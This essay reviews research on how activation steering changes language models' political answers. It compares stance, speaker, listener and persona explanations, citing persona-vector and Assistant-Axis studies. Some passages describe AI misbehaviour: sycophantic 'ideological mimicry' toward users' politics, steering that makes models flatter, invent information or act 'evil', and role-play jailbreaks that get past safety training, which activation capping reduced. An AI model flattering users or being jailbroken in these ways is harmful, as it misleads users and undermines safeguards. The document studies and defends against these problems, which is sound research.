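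Looking at individual essays seems to distinguish a mix of two speakers from a single speaker who has moved to the centre. If the two speakers are equally likely, about half of the essays should be clearly liberal and half clearly conservative, with few in between. The single speaker would write mostly moderate essays.

But a model can simulate many more than two speakers. Suppose their positions z follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If steering changes the log-odds between any two speakers in proportion to the distance between their positions, it multiplies each speaker's weight by e^(kz), where k is the steering strength. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives another normal distribution, with mean μ + kσ² and the same variance.

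For example, with μ = −0.4, σ = 0.5 and k = 2.4, the mean moves to 0.2, the spread stays the same, and no second cluster ever appears. The essays look as if one slightly inconsistent speaker had moved to the right, even though every possible speaker has kept the same opinions.

Two clusters of answers wouldn't show which explanation is right either, because a single speaker's answers will also fall into two groups as their view changes if the question allows only "yes" or "no".

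The mixture also affects how we interpret inconsistent answers. Kang and colleagues point out that a short description leaves most of a person unspecified, so two runs can produce people who disagree without any error by the model. Political questionnaires often ask each question in a new conversation, so a steered model could answer one question as a free-market conservative and the next as a religious one. Its answers together would not form a consistent stance, even if each speaker had one.

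### How well the log-odds model fits

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether steering shifts log-odds by a constant. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and sets of 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Each set matched one of five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, or convinced that life has no meaning.

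Before the question, the prompt could include up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the Assistant had answered as the persona would. The researchers also steered the model with the difference between average activations for the persona's answers and for the opposite answers. They modelled the probability p of an answer that fits the persona as

log(p / (1 − p)) = aα + b + γN^(1−k)

where α is the steering strength, N is the number of earlier exchanges, and a, b, γ and k are constants fitted to the data (this k is unrelated to the push in the previous example). The constant b is the log-odds without steering or examples. Positive values of k make each additional example count for less than the one before. In the terms of probability theory, steering changes the model's prior belief in the persona and the examples provide evidence for it.

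The formula also predicts how many examples the model needs before it is more likely than not to answer as the persona. For example, with γ = 1, k = 0.5 and b = −6, it needs 36 examples without steering, but only 9 if steering adds 3 to the log-odds. A little steering can therefore cause a sudden change when a conversation already has nearly enough examples.

Bigelow and colleagues accurately predicted behaviour at steering strengths that they had left out when fitting the constants. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas, and the correlation for the number of examples needed was 0.97. The correlations for the probabilities were also 0.97 or 0.98 with Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

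This supports the mathematics behind the speaker reading more than the claim that the model is simulating a speaker. A language model's probability of writing "Yes" instead of "No" depends on the difference between two scores. Any vector that changes this difference steadily will produce the same S-shaped curve, whether it encodes a person, an opinion or a tendency to agree. Bigelow and colleagues' model still reached a correlation of 0.96 on a task with no persona, in which the language model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

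Examples of a character's answers and steering along a vector act on the same scale, so one can substitute for the other. If an ideology direction worked the same way, a few earlier replies in a conservative's voice should reduce the steering needed to get a conservative answer. However, none of the five personas was political, and the formula describes averages over many prompts, not individual replies.

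It also fails when steering is too strong. Beyond a threshold that differs between personas, answers drift toward an even split between "Yes" and "No", despite many examples. The essays that Kim and colleagues collected also became incoherent under strong steering. In both cases, strong steering seems to disrupt the model's writing instead of making the intended speaker more certain.

### When the role changes, so can the direction

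If activations depend on which speaker the model is simulating, a readout of the model's views should change when the model switches roles. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this on factual rather than political questions. They trained a logistic regression on the activations of Gemma 3 27B at the words "Yes" and "No" to predict whether the answer was correct. To keep the readout from merely tracking which answer the prompt called for, they included training prompts announcing an "opposite day", on which the model should give wrong answers.

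The researchers then gave Gemma prewritten conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the readout scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. Gemma's accuracy on these questions fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

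In another conversation, two language models argued about whether they are conscious. The readout for questions about consciousness swung back and forth as Gemma played each side. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the swings to role-play, and it would be strange to conclude instead that Gemma changed its mind with every message.

They also replayed conversations in which the user asks for science fiction and the model appears to supply it, including a story about a civilisation inside the Sun. Gemini 2.5 wrote the stories, with some editing by hand. The readout changed much less after these stories than after the role-play conversations. The presence of an idea in the conversation was therefore not enough to move the readout far, and it mattered more whether the model had apparently spoken as someone who believed the idea.

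When Sturgeon and colleagues told models to play historical characters, they found much smaller effects than Lampinen and colleagues did. This may be because a single instruction establishes a role less firmly than several replies in character. The two readouts may also measure different things, as the one used by Lampinen and colleagues may partly reflect what the current speaker would claim.

These findings make it risky to treat a political probe's score during a debate or role-play as the Assistant's opinion. They are only indirect evidence that steering changes the speaker, because the conversation changed the role first and the probe's score changed afterward.

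In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma using a direction they found just before the answer, which normally made the model more likely to say "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to say "No". Throughout the consciousness conversation, it made "Yes" more likely, as intended.

The reversal conflicts with the simplest version of the mixture argument, in which a vector shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every context. That holds only if later layers process the vector the same way in every context, and in the chakras conversation they apparently did not. Researchers usually extract ideology directions from short, isolated prompts, so an effect measured on a first reply may not last through a long political conversation. Lampinen and colleagues studied only a few conversations, though, and the readout changed more in larger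 Gemma models than in small ones.

### Persona prompts as a comparison

If steering selects a speaker, then asking the model to play that speaker should have similar effects. Kabir's results are the closest to a direct comparison. Gemma gave conservative answers both when given a persona prompt and when steered to the right, while Llama often refused in both cases. Llama's refusals suggest that both methods triggered the same restriction, which could be on expressing conservative opinions or on playing conservative characters.

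In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) studied persona prompts on a much larger scale. They had seven chat models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented characters, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a historian of Turkish journalism. The character descriptions mostly concerned work and interests.

These characters covered about 35% of the possible positions on the political compass in Llama 3.1 8B and 49% in the 70B version, but most of the characters in every model were left-wing and libertarian. The Assistant may have influenced them through persona leakage, since its answers usually fall in the same area. However, the invented characters might lean left as a group even without that influence, so their distribution doesn't prove leakage.

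The researchers then added a political label to each description. The label "right-authoritarian" moved Llama 3.1 8B an average of 4.5 points to the right on the economic axis and 3.7 points toward authority on the social axis. "Left-libertarian" moved it only 0.7 and 1.0 points the other way.

The mixture predicts some asymmetry of this kind. If a liberal speaker is already 90% likely, a shift of 3 in log-odds toward liberals raises that probability to 99%, but the same shift toward conservatives lowers it to 31%. Steering of equal strength can therefore appear to have much less effect in the direction the model already leans, even if the model has no special resistance to it.

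In some models, the labels selected unexpected characters. The label "left-libertarian" moved Qwen 2.5 7B 2.8 points to the right on the economic axis, further than "right-authoritarian" did. Mistral and Zephyr, two other small models, also moved right under this label, while all the larger models moved left. The small models may have associated "libertarian" with American supporters of free markets.

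If steering Qwen to the left made it support higher taxes, but prompting it with the label "left-libertarian" made it oppose them, the two methods might have selected different speakers. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would first need a persona prompt that produces the same kind of speaker as the steering vector, perhaps one that names a particular politician.

### Judging bias and casting votes

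Zhang's 2025 paper is a harder test because it applies one ideology direction to different tasks. The direction transferred well to judging whether statements were biased, but less well to predicting votes. Zhang suggests that models encode political ideology in several partly separate structures. Speaker simulation could also explain the difference, because only the voting prompts specified a speaker.

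The voting prompts began "As a liberal" or "As a conservative". Under the liberal prompt, the models kept choosing Biden even when steered. This resembles the second row of the table above, where a persona prompt makes a conservative speaker so unlikely that a shift of 3 raises the chance to only 2%. Zhang considers a similar explanation, that the prompt fixes the model's internal state too firmly for steering to change it.

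A simpler possibility is that the question tested the model's knowledge of liberals instead of its own preference. Anyone familiar with American politics knows which candidate a typical liberal would choose, so a conservative speaker could give the same answer.

With the conservative prompt, steering to the right raised the probability of choosing Trump slightly and inconsistently in Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, but it made Llama-2 more likely to choose Biden. The mixture cannot easily explain the Llama-2 result, because making a conservative speaker even more probable should never make a vote for Biden more likely. Zhang suggests that post-training may redirect strongly conservative states toward more acceptable answers, which would mean that something besides the choice of speaker affects the vote.

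The bias task did not specify a speaker, and steering had clearer effects there. When steered left, Llama-2 called more statements conservative at all five settings Zhang tried, from 8 to 96 attention heads, and Qwen-2.5 did so at four of the five. This is consistent with the model simulating a left-wing speaker, but equally consistent with an Assistant whose own position had moved left.

Llama-3.1 did the opposite at four settings, calling more statements liberal when steered left. Zhang proposes that post-training merged the model's representation of its own political side with its representation of the statement's side. On this account, steering changed how the model classified the statements without necessarily changing its stance or the speaker it was simulating.

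Zhang reports some very strong correlations between steering strength and the average label, such as −0.99 for Qwen-2.5 with 32 heads altered. Each is calculated from only seven steering strengths. The correlations show that the labels changed steadily, but not by how much.

A better comparison would remove the difference in speakers. Researchers could ask for a vote without assigning a political identity, then ask for judgements of bias "as a liberal" and "as a conservative". If the persona prompts block steering, votes should become easier to steer without them, and judgements of bias should become harder to steer with them. If votes depend on separate representations, they should stay hard to steer even without the persona.

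Zhang's third task, rewriting statements to make them neutral, shows that steering can override an instruction. When steered left, the model added references to "systemic oppression" and an ongoing struggle for justice to a statement about respecting privacy while making all students feel safe. An activist might write that way, but so might an Assistant that had come to see those ideas as neutral. When steered right, the model mentioned individuals' actions and preferences, then became incoherent, leaving too little text to identify a speaker.

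### The politics of the listener

The direction might instead represent the person the model is talking to. On this view, which is close to Tam's, steering the model to the right makes the user seem conservative. The Assistant is still the speaker, but it gives a conservative answer because the user seems to want one, which is a form of sycophancy.

Chat models respond to such information. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues use the term "ideological mimicry" for shifts toward the political position that the user's words or background suggest. They gave models 2,700 user biographies that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education, followed by questions from national election surveys. Stated ideology affected the answers far more than any other attribute. In the open models, it explained 12% to 37% of the variation that remained after accounting for the other factors, while no other attribute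 explained more than 2%.

Users can also reveal their politics through the assumptions in a question, for example by mentioning either pressure on public services or economic growth before asking about immigration. Across all ten models, opposing assumptions moved answers by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for politically contested terms. Some of the 1.14-point shift may come from models agreeing with the assumption itself, because the paired questions made different claims.

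Models may assume something about users' politics even when users say nothing about themselves. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models which answer a questioner wanted to hear. When told nothing about the questioner, the models picked the option favoured by Democrats 75% of the time. That share rose to 87% for a self-described progressive Democrat and fell to 19% for a conservative Republican. These guesses match how the models' answers changed, though a model's explanation of its behaviour can be wrong.

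The conservative cue also changed the answers far more than the progressive cue did. Without either cue, the models answered more like Democrats on 70–77% of highly partisan questions. The progressive cue raised that share to 85–93%, while the conservative cue lowered it to 14–43%. A ceiling effect could explain the difference, since models that already lean left have little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel consider this, but they also suggest that the default prompt already implies a questioner who wants a Democratic-leaning answer.

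A ceiling probably explains only part of the difference between the two cues. If we convert the midpoint of each range to log-odds, which removes the ceiling, the progressive cue shifts the models by about 1.1 and the conservative cue by about 1.9, still nearly twice as much. This supports the second suggestion, because if a model treats the questioner as liberal by default, a statement that the user is progressive adds less information than a statement that the user is conservative.

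The mixture formula works just as well if z describes the listener. Each possible user then has a probability, and the model writes the reply the Assistant would give that user. A push toward conservative users would produce the same S-shaped curve and the same shift in average slant as a push toward conservative speakers. The experiments by Bigelow and colleagues don't distinguish the two explanations because they never varied the user's identity.

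Tam's lists of cities fit well with the view that the Assistant is trying to please a conservative, but Michael Barone's byline does not. The Assistant would have no obvious reason to sign its reply with Barone's name.

The answer may also depend on how researchers obtained the direction. Tam's direction came from tweets that the model read but did not write. In a chat, much of what a model reads comes from the user, so a direction that identifies the politics of a text's author could easily identify the user's politics too. Kim and colleagues put the politician's name at the start of the model's reply, just before the words it would attribute to that politician, so their direction is more likely to represent whoever the model is about to quote or imitate.

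## The case that steering moves a personality trait or the Assistant persona

Steering could make a model's answer about Medicare for All hostile by making the model more hostile in general, without changing its view on health insurance or selecting a different persona. Researchers can add hostility, flattery or humour to a chat model by much the same method they use to add an ideology, and a vector built from political text could contain such traits as well as ideology.

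### Directions for character traits

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises a method by Runjin Chen and colleagues that needs only the name of a trait and a short description of it. A language model turns these into pairs of system prompts, which are instructions that precede a conversation. For "impolite", one prompt might ask for harsh replies and the other for respectful ones. A chat model answers the same questions under both prompts, and another model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. The persona vector is the difference between two averages:

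v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Chen and colleagues worked mainly with three traits, "evil", sycophancy and hallucination, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent information. The vectors' activity before an answer began predicted how the model would behave. When fine-tuning had given a model one of these traits, subtracting the vector reduced the trait but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during fine-tuning kept the model from learning the trait, with little or no drop in that score.

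Tam found that the steered model invented untraceable quotations when pushed toward either party. The hallucination vector suggests a non-political explanation, which is that the partisan direction overlaps with it. But that overlap would explain the inventions for only one party, because pushing the model toward the other would make it more accurate.

Trait vectors seem to capture dispositions rather than isolated phrases. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted vectors for four pairs of opposite traits, such as hostile and patient, without using either vector in a pair to build the other. Steering with the two vectors in a pair still produced roughly mirror-image changes in hostility and emotional warmth, and the text stayed coherent where these changes appeared.

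A system prompt that describes a character can cancel the effect of a trait vector. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a model chose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half of them typical of extraverts. Steering moved its choices from one extreme to the other, but had no effect once the system prompt described a character. By contrast, Gilg and colleagues' preference direction worked under all six of their persona prompts. If political steering mostly moves a trait, a persona prompt might weaken it, as Zhang's "As a liberal" prompt may have done. But we would expect the same on the speaker reading.

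### The Assistant among 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared whole characters instead of single traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the models answered 240 questions under each prompt, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. The models also gave 1,200 answers to the questions as themselves.

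A judge model sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play (where the model still identified as an AI), and no role-play. Lu and colleagues then averaged the activations over the words of the responses, separately for full and partial role-play, which produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Four components accounted for 70% of the variation in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions along this component were very similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92.

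The default Assistant lay almost at the end of this first component. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from the edge. On the next nine components it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer edge, so it was extreme only in this one respect. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as

a = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the fully played roles

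At the middle layer of each model, this vector had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The axis seems to exist in some form before post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the same responses through the base version of Gemma, the first component was nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.93. When they steered base models toward the Assistant end, completions of "My job is to" more often described therapists and consultants, and less often a spiritual or religious purpose. Because religious Americans tend to be more conservative, the axis could have some political slant even though it comes from roles like "bard" and "reviewer".

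### Steering away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of the axis by choosing 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asking the models questions like "What is your name?" Without steering, Qwen answered one of these prompts with its own name and developer. When steered away from the Assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. In the economist role, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Gemma's answers more often had nonhuman identities, while Llama's were evenly split between human and nonhuman ones.

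This could explain why politically steered text carried a columnist's byline, without any political cause. A model that has moved away from the Assistant more readily adopts another persona, and the prompt influences which one. The effects of stronger steering fit this explanation less well. Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style when steered far from the Assistant, whereas the essays that Kim and colleagues steered too hard became repetitive. Their models were older and smaller, which may account for the difference, but if an ideology direction consisted largely of movement away from the Assistant, we might expect at least some of those essays to be mystical.

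Distance from the Assistant also does not determine what the new character is like. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role, then asked it a harmful question. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon. Across roles, the correlation between position on the Assistant Axis and the rate of harmful answers was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Similarly, a socialist and a libertarian could be equally far from the Assistant, so something other than the axis must determine which of them appears.

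A model can also play a role while keeping much of the Assistant persona. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to compare Gemma 3 4B's ordinary Assistant replies with its short stories and its replies in the role of a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog. The role-played replies kept features associated with the Assistant, while the stories mostly lacked them. In the middle and later layers, the features that most clearly induced Assistant behaviour were active for the roles but not for the stories, though there were only five such features at one layer and two at the other. A steered model that answers a question as a conservative may therefore still be partly the Assistant, whereas the podcast description in Tam's experiments is closer to a story.

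### Activation capping

Models also drift along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Lu and colleagues tested four kinds of conversation, none of them about politics.

To limit this drift, they developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when its position on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

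h′ = h − a · min(h · a − τ, 0)

where a has length one. If τ is 5 and the position h · a is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2a and brings the position up to 5. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their collection of responses, which was close to the Assistant's average. They applied the cap at eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

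They tested capping on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The prompts they used asked the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests, and worked 65% to 89% of the time without capping. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

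Steering toward the Assistant also reduced harmful answers, and two of the published examples are political. When Llama 3.3 70B played an author who favours the subjugation of women, it proposed limiting women to advisory roles in politics. After steering, it suggested education and training programmes. When it played an eco-extremist, it proposed vandalism and cyber attacks. After steering, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

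Steering along the Assistant Axis can thus change a political recommendation, even though nobody used political labels to build the axis. In these examples, it made a reactionary and a radical environmentalist more moderate but did not move both toward the same party.

### Zealots on both sides

The roles and traits least similar to the default Assistant also suggest that steering toward partisanship could move a model away from that persona. In Gemma, the five least similar roles were the fool, zealot, poet, hoarder and narcissist. Llama's list also included the zealot, but Qwen's did not. Among traits, "zealous" was one of the least similar to Gemma's Assistant, while "calm" and "moderate" were among the most similar. Llama's Assistant was "diplomatic" and "patient", and unlike "petty" or "sarcastic" characters.

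Whether an ideology direction contains such a push depends on what researchers subtract from what. Let a be the Assistant Axis and s a direction at right angles to it that separates the two political sides, both of length one. Suppose the average activation for liberal text is −d_L a − s and the average for conservative text is −d_C a + s, where d_L and d_C measure how far each side is from the Assistant. The ideology direction is the difference:

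conservative − liberal = 2s − (d_C − d_L)a

If both sides are equally zealous, d_C equals d_L and the ideology direction doesn't overlap with the Assistant Axis. A vector that contrasts partisan text with neutral text would still overlap with it. For the ideology direction to have a cosine of −0.3 with the axis, conservative text would have to be about 0.63 further from the Assistant than liberal text, on a scale where the political distance between the two sides is 2.

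Such an overlap is possible, since the Assistant's own answers tend to lean left. But it can explain a loss of balance on only one side, and in Tam's Medicare example steering in either direction produced a verdict. It also does not explain why Llama refused when steered to the right.

Pushes in both directions can also weaken the Assistant for a different reason. Llama's layers rescale each activation to a standard length before processing it, so adding anything at right angles to the Assistant Axis shrinks the Assistant's share. A push 30% as long as the activation increases the total length by a factor of √1.09, or 1.044, and so reduces that share by about 4%. Tam's pushes were at most this large, so rescaling alone is unlikely to have removed the Assistant's usual balance.

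### Moods and German policy questions

Models also have directions for emotions. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues extracted them from two open models in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, after earlier research had found them in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main dimension of variation among these directions tracked valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is), with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83.

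In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, steering Mistral 7B toward pleasant emotions moved its answers to policy questions to the left, and steering it toward unpleasant ones moved them to the right. The questions came from the Wahl-O-Mat, a popular online questionnaire that compares a voter's answers with those of German parties.

The result for emotions comes from one model. Qwen 2.5 7B gave locked answers to 89% of the policy statements and Gemma 2 9B to 95%, leaving little variation for an emotion to influence. The audit concludes from Mistral's unchanged party rankings that positions on concrete policies and partisan identity need to be measured separately. A simpler possible explanation is that a party's rank depends on the sum of many answers, so a few small shifts may not change the order.

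The same audit also tested a vector built from the contrast between deontological moral reasoning, which judges actions by rules and duties, and consequentialist reasoning, which judges them by their outcomes. In Mistral, the vector shifted answers to moral questions as intended, with a correlation of −0.97 between steering strength and the model's moral position, but it had no comparable effect on either of the two political tests. In Gemma, it did not even affect answers to the moral questions. The Mistral result shows that a vector can change a model's values without changing its politics, which makes the effect of emotions more interesting.

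As with the Political Compass results, a general tendency to agree could also explain the shift. A cheerful model might agree with more statements, and agreeing may more often be the left-leaning answer.

A political direction could easily encode an emotion as well. Some of the features that best identified Republican tweets in Tam's study activated on attacks on the administration, and opposition parties generally have more to complain about. If the Republican tweets were angrier on average, steering to the right would also add some anger, and Mistral's results suggest that this alone could move policy answers to the right. Researchers could check this using tweets from periods when each party was in opposition.

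### Changes in reasoning, tone and self-reference

Steering also changes how a model writes, even when researchers only want to change what it chooses. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this by steering Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B on 11 behaviours, including seeking wealth, accepting the use of force and opposing LGBTQ rights. It used 8,284 questions, each with two opposing answers.

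To decide which changes to measure, the researchers had a judge model describe the differences between 288 pairs of steered and unsteered responses. They merged similar descriptions and dropped those on which the judge and a human annotator disagreed too often, which left 15 dimensions, including formality, emotional tone, reasoning depth and self-reference. The judge then scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on every dimension. Across three models, 11 behaviours and 15 dimensions, 424 of the 495 comparisons (86%) showed a statistically significant change.

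| Dimension | Effect of steering |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Rose in 94% of comparisons |
| Contradiction | Rose in 91% |
| Metaphor | Rose in 76% |
| Evidence for claims | Fell in 49%, rose in 33% |
| Formality | Fell in 46%, rose in 30% |
| Reasoning depth | Generally rose in Qwen, fell in Llama and Gemma |
| Emotional tone | Mixed |
| Self-reference | Generally rose |

Several of these changes resemble the effects of political steering. For example, the Llama-2 essay that both supported and opposed same-sex marriage contradicts itself. A critic of the view that steering changes a model's stance could say that steering made the essay incoherent and that GPT-4o misclassified the incoherence as a moderate position.

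But a simple overlap between vectors poorly explains the most consistent changes. Adarsh and colleagues steered equally strongly in both directions, and ambiguity rose overall, which suggests that a push in either direction made the text less clear. If a behaviour vector had simply overlapped with an ambiguity vector, pushing one way would have raised ambiguity and pushing the other way would have lowered it, so the average change would have been close to zero.

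Their measurements of the vectors support this. In the middle layers, where they steered, the behaviour vectors were almost at right angles to the vectors for these dimensions, and the two sets overlapped only in later layers. A near-zero cosine at the steering layer therefore does not guarantee that the model's tone will stay the same.

Adarsh and colleagues also tried to undo the side effects on six dimensions by adding or subtracting a second vector while the original steering continued. This returned the affected dimension to its unsteered score in 78% of cases. Removing excess reasoning worked 96% of the time, but restoring lost reasoning worked only 63% of the time. In about 93% of the successful corrections, the correction did not change which of the two answers the model favoured.

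This is evidence against a strong form of the trait reading. If an answer had changed only because the model became less formal or less careful, correcting that dimension should have reversed the change more often. But the corrections dealt with one dimension at a time, and emotional tone was not among the six dimensions corrected.

### The size of an overlap

Suppose an ideology direction v has a cosine of 0.3 with the Assistant Axis a. If both have length one, we can write

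v = 0.3a + 0.954b

where b also has length one and is at right angles to a. The Assistant part holds 0.3² = 0.09, or 9%, of the squared length of v. Removing it leaves a vector of length √0.91, which is 95.4% of the original.

A cosine of 0.3 is still far larger than chance would produce. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in absolute value, so 0.3 is about 19 times as large.

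The effect of the overlap also depends on how strongly the model responds to each part. For a small push, the change in an output, such as the log-odds of giving a blunt verdict, is approximately

α(0.3g_a + 0.954g_b)

where g_a and g_b measure how sensitive the output is to a and b. If it is ten times as sensitive to the Assistant Axis, with g_a = 10 and g_b = 1, the two parts contribute 3 and 0.954. The part with 9% of the squared length then produces 76% of the effect.

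Whether a shift along the Assistant Axis is large also depends on how much ordinary replies vary along it. With α = 20, the same vector moves the activation 6 units along the axis. If ordinary replies have a standard deviation of 2 units, this is a shift of three standard deviations, which would take a typical reply well outside the usual range.

Small overlaps between directions can affect behaviour. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 directions from pairs of opposite words, such as "soft" and "hard". Steering a word along one direction changed how the model rated it on the others, roughly in proportion to the cosine between them. For example, making "piano" more beautiful would also tend to make it softer. Both the intended effects and the side effects were much smaller in a 70-billion-parameter Llama than in a 3-billion-parameter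 one.

Researchers might respond by removing every direction that distinguishes one persona from another, but this could also remove ideology. Suppose the personas include a liberal and a conservative campaigner who have the same manner, education and temper. Their vectors differ only in politics, so the difference between them is an ideology direction. Any subspace that contains both vectors also contains this direction, so removing the subspace removes it too.

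Partial overlaps also add up. If v has a cosine of 0.3 with each of ten mutually orthogonal persona directions, those directions together account for 90% of its squared length, and removing them all leaves 32% of its length. A loss of political effect would then be hard to interpret, because the stance reading also predicts that loss. Removing the Assistant Axis alone is a fairer comparison.

### What researchers have measured

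No one appears to have published the cosine between an ideology direction and the Assistant Axis, so the 0.3 above is only an illustration. For compliance, Zhong and Li found a cosine with the Assistant Axis of 0.10 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.13 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Cosines with a random direction were below 0.045. Compliance is therefore largely separate from the Assistant persona, but partisanship may not be.

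The answer will also depend on how researchers define the Assistant. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports a persona vector for the Assistant, built by Chen and colleagues' method, with a cosine of 0.831 with the published Assistant Axis. That is high, but 31% of each vector's squared length is still orthogonal to the other. An ideology direction with a cosine of 0.3 with one of these vectors could in principle have any cosine between −0.28 and 0.78 with the other.

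The nearest political measurement comes from *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026), which compared a liberal–conservative direction with directions for other qualities in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With no system prompt, "liberal" had cosines of −0.03 to 0.10 with "us" (as opposed to "them"), "good", "successful", "strong" and "wise". Telling the model to respond as a liberal Democrat raised these to between 0.37 and 0.52. Telling it to respond as a conservative Republican aligned "conservative" with the same qualities about as strongly. The conservative prompt also gave "conservative" a cosine of 0.39 with "hard", compared with 0.08 under the liberal prompt.

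These changes affected what steering did. Kozlowski and colleagues steered the model along one direction and measured the side effects on how it judged words along another, such as good or bad. Under the conservative prompt, the side effects had a correlation of 0.74 with the cosines measured under that prompt and 0.57 with those measured under the liberal prompt. Under the liberal prompt, the correlation was 0.59 with that prompt's own cosines and 0.44 with those from the conservative prompt.

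How much an ideology direction affects toughness or approval may therefore depend on the model's current persona. If steering makes the model take on a partisan persona, the same vector could begin to affect traits that it barely affected in the Assistant persona. Researchers would need to measure the vector's overlap with the Assistant Axis under partisan persona prompts as well as under the default prompt.

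## Whether a changed opinion and a changed character are different things

All three readings assume that a character can change its opinions and remain the same character, which a sceptic could deny. If Marks and colleagues are right that a chat model answers by simulating characters, "the model's stance" can only mean the stance of some character, normally the Assistant. An Assistant with new politics might then count as a new character, in which case the stance and speaker readings would describe the same event.

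A stance needs a holder, but a change in politics doesn't necessarily create a new character. It would if a character were only a complete list of opinions, like each author in Andreas's imagined encyclopedia. But by that definition, a new view about tipping in restaurants would also create a new character, and nobody could ever change their mind.

### What could hold a political view

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which entity, if any, has the beliefs and desires that people attribute to a chatbot. Philosophers call this the individuation question. It matters here because an entity can change its mind only if that same entity held first the old opinion and then the new one.

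In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the underlying network as a candidate for what we talk to, because it is an abstract mathematical function that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently from one context to another. The network is an especially poor candidate for what holds a steered political stance. Steering leaves the network's weights unchanged, so if the weights held the stance, steering could not change it.

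The hardware is no better a candidate, because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and each chip also works on many other users' conversations. This problem motivates the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of which machines it uses. Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of instances linked by the conversation's history, which continues even if the company switches to a different model halfway through.

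Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to threads, without claiming that they have real beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, so even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has one about the shape of the apartment. A steered model that consistently argues against Medicare for All therefore has a quasi-belief that the proposal is bad. A model told to play a Republican senator has it too, so we can't use this definition to tell whether the speaker changed.

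Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, makes a similar complaint. An instruction to act as a villain reverses a model's quasi-beliefs at once, and Congdon asks whether the user is then talking to someone else or to the same simulator playing a new character. Congdon concludes that quasi-beliefs which a single prompt can reverse are better described as predictions that depend heavily on context. That seems too strong as a general rule, because it ignores how much else the prompt changed. The prompt gave the model a role to play, and statements made in a role don't show that the speaker has no opinions outside it.

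### Instances and personas

Beckmann and Butlin defend three answers to the individuation question without choosing between them. Their case for one answer, the virtual instance, rests on attention, which links each new token to information the model stored about earlier ones. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a prediction that follows 100 earlier tokens uses 64,000 of these links, each carrying 128 numbers.

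Some of the links between one step and the next carry something like an intention. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the model began the new line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin use this to argue against Jonathan Birch, who claims that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion because the transcript is almost all that connects one step of a conversation to the next. Keeling and Street (2026) also argue against Birch in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*.

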